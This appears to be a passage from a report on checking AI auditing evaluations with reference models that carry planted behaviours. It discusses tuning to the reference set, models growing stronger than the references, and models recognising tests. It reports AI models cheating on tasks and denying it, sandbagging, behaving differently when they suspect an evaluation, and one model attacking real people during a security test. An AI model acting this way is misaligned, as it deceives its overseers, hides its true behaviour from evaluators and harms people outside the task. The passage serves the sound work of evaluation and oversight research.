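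### Tuning to the reference set

Developers who keep testing against the same reference models will eventually build an evaluation that suits those models. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its software on 30 reference models, and every version has a true detection rate of 80 per cent. If the results are independent, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one version will detect 27 or more. The team would then report a detection rate of at least 90 per cent for its best version, although the true rate is still 80 per cent.

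Sheshadri and colleagues tried to limit this by developing their tools on 12 of their models, which covered six behaviours. However, some of their published results for those behaviours include the development models. For instance, the figures for deference and animal welfare each cover all four models with that behaviour, including two used in development. A stricter test would report results only for the other 44 models, or better still, only for the eight behaviours not used in development.

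The remedy is to keep a private reserve of reference models and use each one in only one check. Once the reference team publishes the labels so that others can study the errors, those models join the development set and the next check needs new ones. The reserve should include new behaviours as well as new models, because software developed to detect flattery will probably detect it in any model that flatters. The evaluation team should also report how many versions of its software it tried.

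AuditBench's models and training data are public, so anyone can compare tools on them, which makes them excellent for development. But they are a poor choice for a final test, because an evaluation team might have practised on them and the AI agent doing the testing might have read about them.

### References weaker than the models of concern

The main AuditBench set is built on a Llama model from December 2024, but an evaluator in late 2026 wants to assess much stronger models. A newer model may hide its behaviour better or detect flaws in the tests that a weaker one would miss.

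A failed check is still informative. If an auditing agent finds the behaviour in only 22 per cent of runs on a hard Llama model, it is unlikely to do much better on a stronger model that hides the same behaviour just as well. A successful check is much weaker evidence, because both good and mediocre evaluations should succeed on easy cases.

A series of reference models of increasing capability shows how the detection rate changes with capability. If the evaluation finds 95 per cent of planted behaviours in small models, 85 per cent in medium ones and 70 per cent in large ones, evaluators should not expect it to find more than 70 per cent in a model more capable than any in the series.

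Reference models whose time horizons increase by a constant factor can still be unevenly spaced in ability. Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily beyond that. If the references had time horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, the first two would be close together in ability and the third far ahead, so most of the range would have no reference in it.

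Strong models can also cause grading errors that weak reference models never trigger. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it tested for cheating on security tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A grader that checks only the final answer may pass a model that found a shortcut, and so overstate its ability. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if that holds, the evaluator needs to know whether the grader would catch a model that cheats.

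An evaluator can use a weak model in place of a strong one if the weak model has learned to cheat. One AuditBench behaviour is writing programs that contain the expected test results and presenting them as complete solutions. The evaluator can run a model with this behaviour on a coding evaluation and see whether the grader awards it any points. This checks the grader's response to one known kind of cheating, though a stronger model may cheat in other ways.

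### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas seismic waves are the same whether or not anyone measures them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of new models before their release. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this finding.

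Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it had acted on this possibility as well as considered it. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in the model's behaviour.

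The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 test conversations is about 1 in 38,000. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of them, the chance is 67 per cent. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but finding no misbehaviour in such an evaluation would not rule it out.

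Ordinary reference models don't test for this problem, because most planted behaviours appear whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. An evaluation could find 90 per cent of them and still miss nearly every model that behaves well only under test. The reference set therefore needs some models trained to act differently when they detect an evaluation, and others that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite examples of both, as well as an exercise in which auditors who could not examine the models' internal workings failed to identify the underperforming ones. These models are probably the hardest to identify in any reference set, and evaluators should report the results for them separately.

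Evaluators can also run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves the same way both times, its suspicions probably have less effect on its behavior. The comparison is less informative when a model suspects a test even in the realistic version, because the evaluator then has almost no runs without that suspicion.

Bad behaviour remains useful evidence even when the model says it thought nothing was real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and ran other companies' models through it for comparison. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently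 attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The other models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

The original incident served as a known case for checking the simulation. The model behaved much the same in both, which makes the simulation more credible as evidence about real conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has that suspicion.

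### How soon a reference set goes stale

A reference model stays fixed while the models it has to represent change. METR tracks their progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's time horizon for the leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months.

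How long a set of reference models stays useful depends on how large a gap the evaluator will accept between the strongest reference and the best models. If the two start level and the evaluator accepts a fourfold gap in time horizon, the set lasts two doublings, or about seven months. After a year, the best models' horizon would be ten times as long as the strongest reference's. ErnestScribbler found that the labels could be off by a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a little over four months of progress, so an evaluator may not know to within several months when a set has expired.

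These estimates could go out of date. METR also studied progress at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double the earlier pace, a reference set that would have lasted a year would last about six months, with a range of about four to nine months.

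Tasks, like reference models, become outdated as AI improves. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Once the best models complete nearly all the tasks, a new reference model would be of little use, because both it and the models of concern would score close to 100 per cent. The evaluator has to replace the tasks too, and then check the new ones against known models.

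A control that lacks a piece of knowledge remains a good test for false alarms as long as its answers still resemble those of current models. Reference models for test recognition may go out of date sooner, because a model built to imitate how last year's systems responded to tests may no longer respond as current ones do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

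Making a new set of reference models every few months would be expensive. An evaluator can reduce the cost by reusing the training data to plant the same behaviour in each new open-weight model, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, and then measuring the behaviour again. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so a company that wants reference models as capable as its newest model has to make them itself or give the reference team secure access to that model.

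### Catching changes in the evaluation with a fixed model

Any evaluator can start using a saved open-weight model as a reference now. Anyone can download the model's weights, and they stay the same for as long as someone keeps the file, so this check avoids the problem of staleness. The evaluator runs the evaluation on this model every month and after every software change. If the score changes by more than chance allows, something in the evaluation has changed. Mine blasts serve a similar purpose for a seismic network, although each blast is slightly different.

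The evaluator should compare results task by task. Suppose the model scores about 62 per cent on 1,000 tasks. If the monthly runs used different tasks, the score could change by up to about 4 points through chance alone. Now suppose the tasks stay the same, and 40 change from pass to fail since last month while 15 change from fail to pass. The score has dropped by only 2.5 points, but if the changes were due to chance, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand.

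To find the cause, the evaluator can save the model's old answers and have the current grader mark them again. If the marks change, the grader has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the AI model behind it. If the marks stay the same, the cause is more likely to be in the prompts, the tools, the time limits or the computers that run the model. The evaluator should first measure how much the marks vary when nothing has changed, because GPT-5 gave noticeably different scores when Gupta and colleagues had it judge the same conversation several times.

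Two or three fixed models that score between about 30 and 70 per cent give the best chance of noticing that an evaluation has become harder or easier. A model that already fails nearly every task has little room to score lower if the evaluation becomes harder, and one that passes nearly every task has little room to score higher if it becomes easier. For an evaluation of behaviour, the evaluator can use a model with a planted trait and a control model without it.

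Rerunning a fixed model can reveal changes in the evaluation, but not errors that have been there from the start or faults that affect only models stronger than the fixed one.

Certifying an evaluation for a new frontier model is therefore a much larger claim. It would require enough reference models of similar ability to support the stated miss rate, and evidence that the new model responds to tests as they do. Until evaluators have these, a certificate should describe the check actually carried out. For example, it could state that a named version of the evaluation found 27 of 30 behaviours planted by listed methods in models up to a stated ability, with one false alarm among 30 controls.
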